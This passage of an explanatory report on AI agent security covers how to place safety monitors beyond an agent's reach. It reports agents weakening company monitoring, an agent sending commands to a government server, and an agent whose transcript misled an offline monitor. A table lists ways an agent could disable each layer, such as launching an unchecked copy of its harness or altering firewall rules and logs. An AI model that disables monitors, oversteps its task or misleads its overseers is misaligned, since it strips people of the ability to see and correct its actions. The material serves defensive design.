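Fixing the flaw would have prevented the break-in, whoever attempted it. OpenAI would have found it much harder to block outbound traffic than Anthropic would have in its exercises, because research on medical spending requires access to public websites. A tool-call reviewer might have been more suitable, because sending commands to a government server is plainly outside a research task, whereas permitted and forbidden actions look alike in a hacking exercise. But the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

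### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A monitor therefore needs to run where the agent has no permission to change it. If they share an account, the agent may switch the monitor off because it is in the way of a task, or because an attacker has hijacked the agent and wants the monitor off.

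The Nx malware switched off the AI tools' permission prompts with just a command-line option. Any program running under the developer's account could have done the same, and so could an agent with shell access, by starting a second copy of its harness without the checks.

The table applies this principle to each layer. The weaknesses and placements are inferred from how the layers work.

| Layer | How an agent could weaken it | Safer placement |
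|---|---|---|
| Agent-level monitor | Edit the harness's settings, or start another copy without checks | A separate service that every model request or tool call has to pass through |
| Host sensor | Stop it after gaining full control of the machine | Outside the agent's virtual machine, with records sent elsewhere immediately |
| Network control | Change firewall rules on its own machine | A separate gateway for which the agent has no credentials |
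| Control-plane log | Turn off logging with an administrator's key | A separate account that the agent's keys can't alter |

A monitor that runs as a separate service still has to receive the agent's actions. If a second copy of the harness can reach a model by another route, the monitor may never see what that copy does, so network controls have to block the other routes. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block all sandbox connections by default except those to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox.

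The monitor should also finish checking an action before the agent can take it. Anthropic's new classifier for test environments blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the task ends automatically, staff don't have to decide whether to let it continue. OpenAI's staff faced that decision after the June 27 alert and let the evaluation continue, Axios reported.

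Separate permissions protect a monitor from tampering, but it can still be misled. Mythos 5 never interfered with Anthropic's offline monitor, which read its transcript afterwards and accepted it as accurate. The EchoLeak email got past a filter that the attacker could not change. A monitor therefore also needs evidence that neither the agent nor an attacker has written, such as a host sensor's list of processes or a gateway's record of where the data went.
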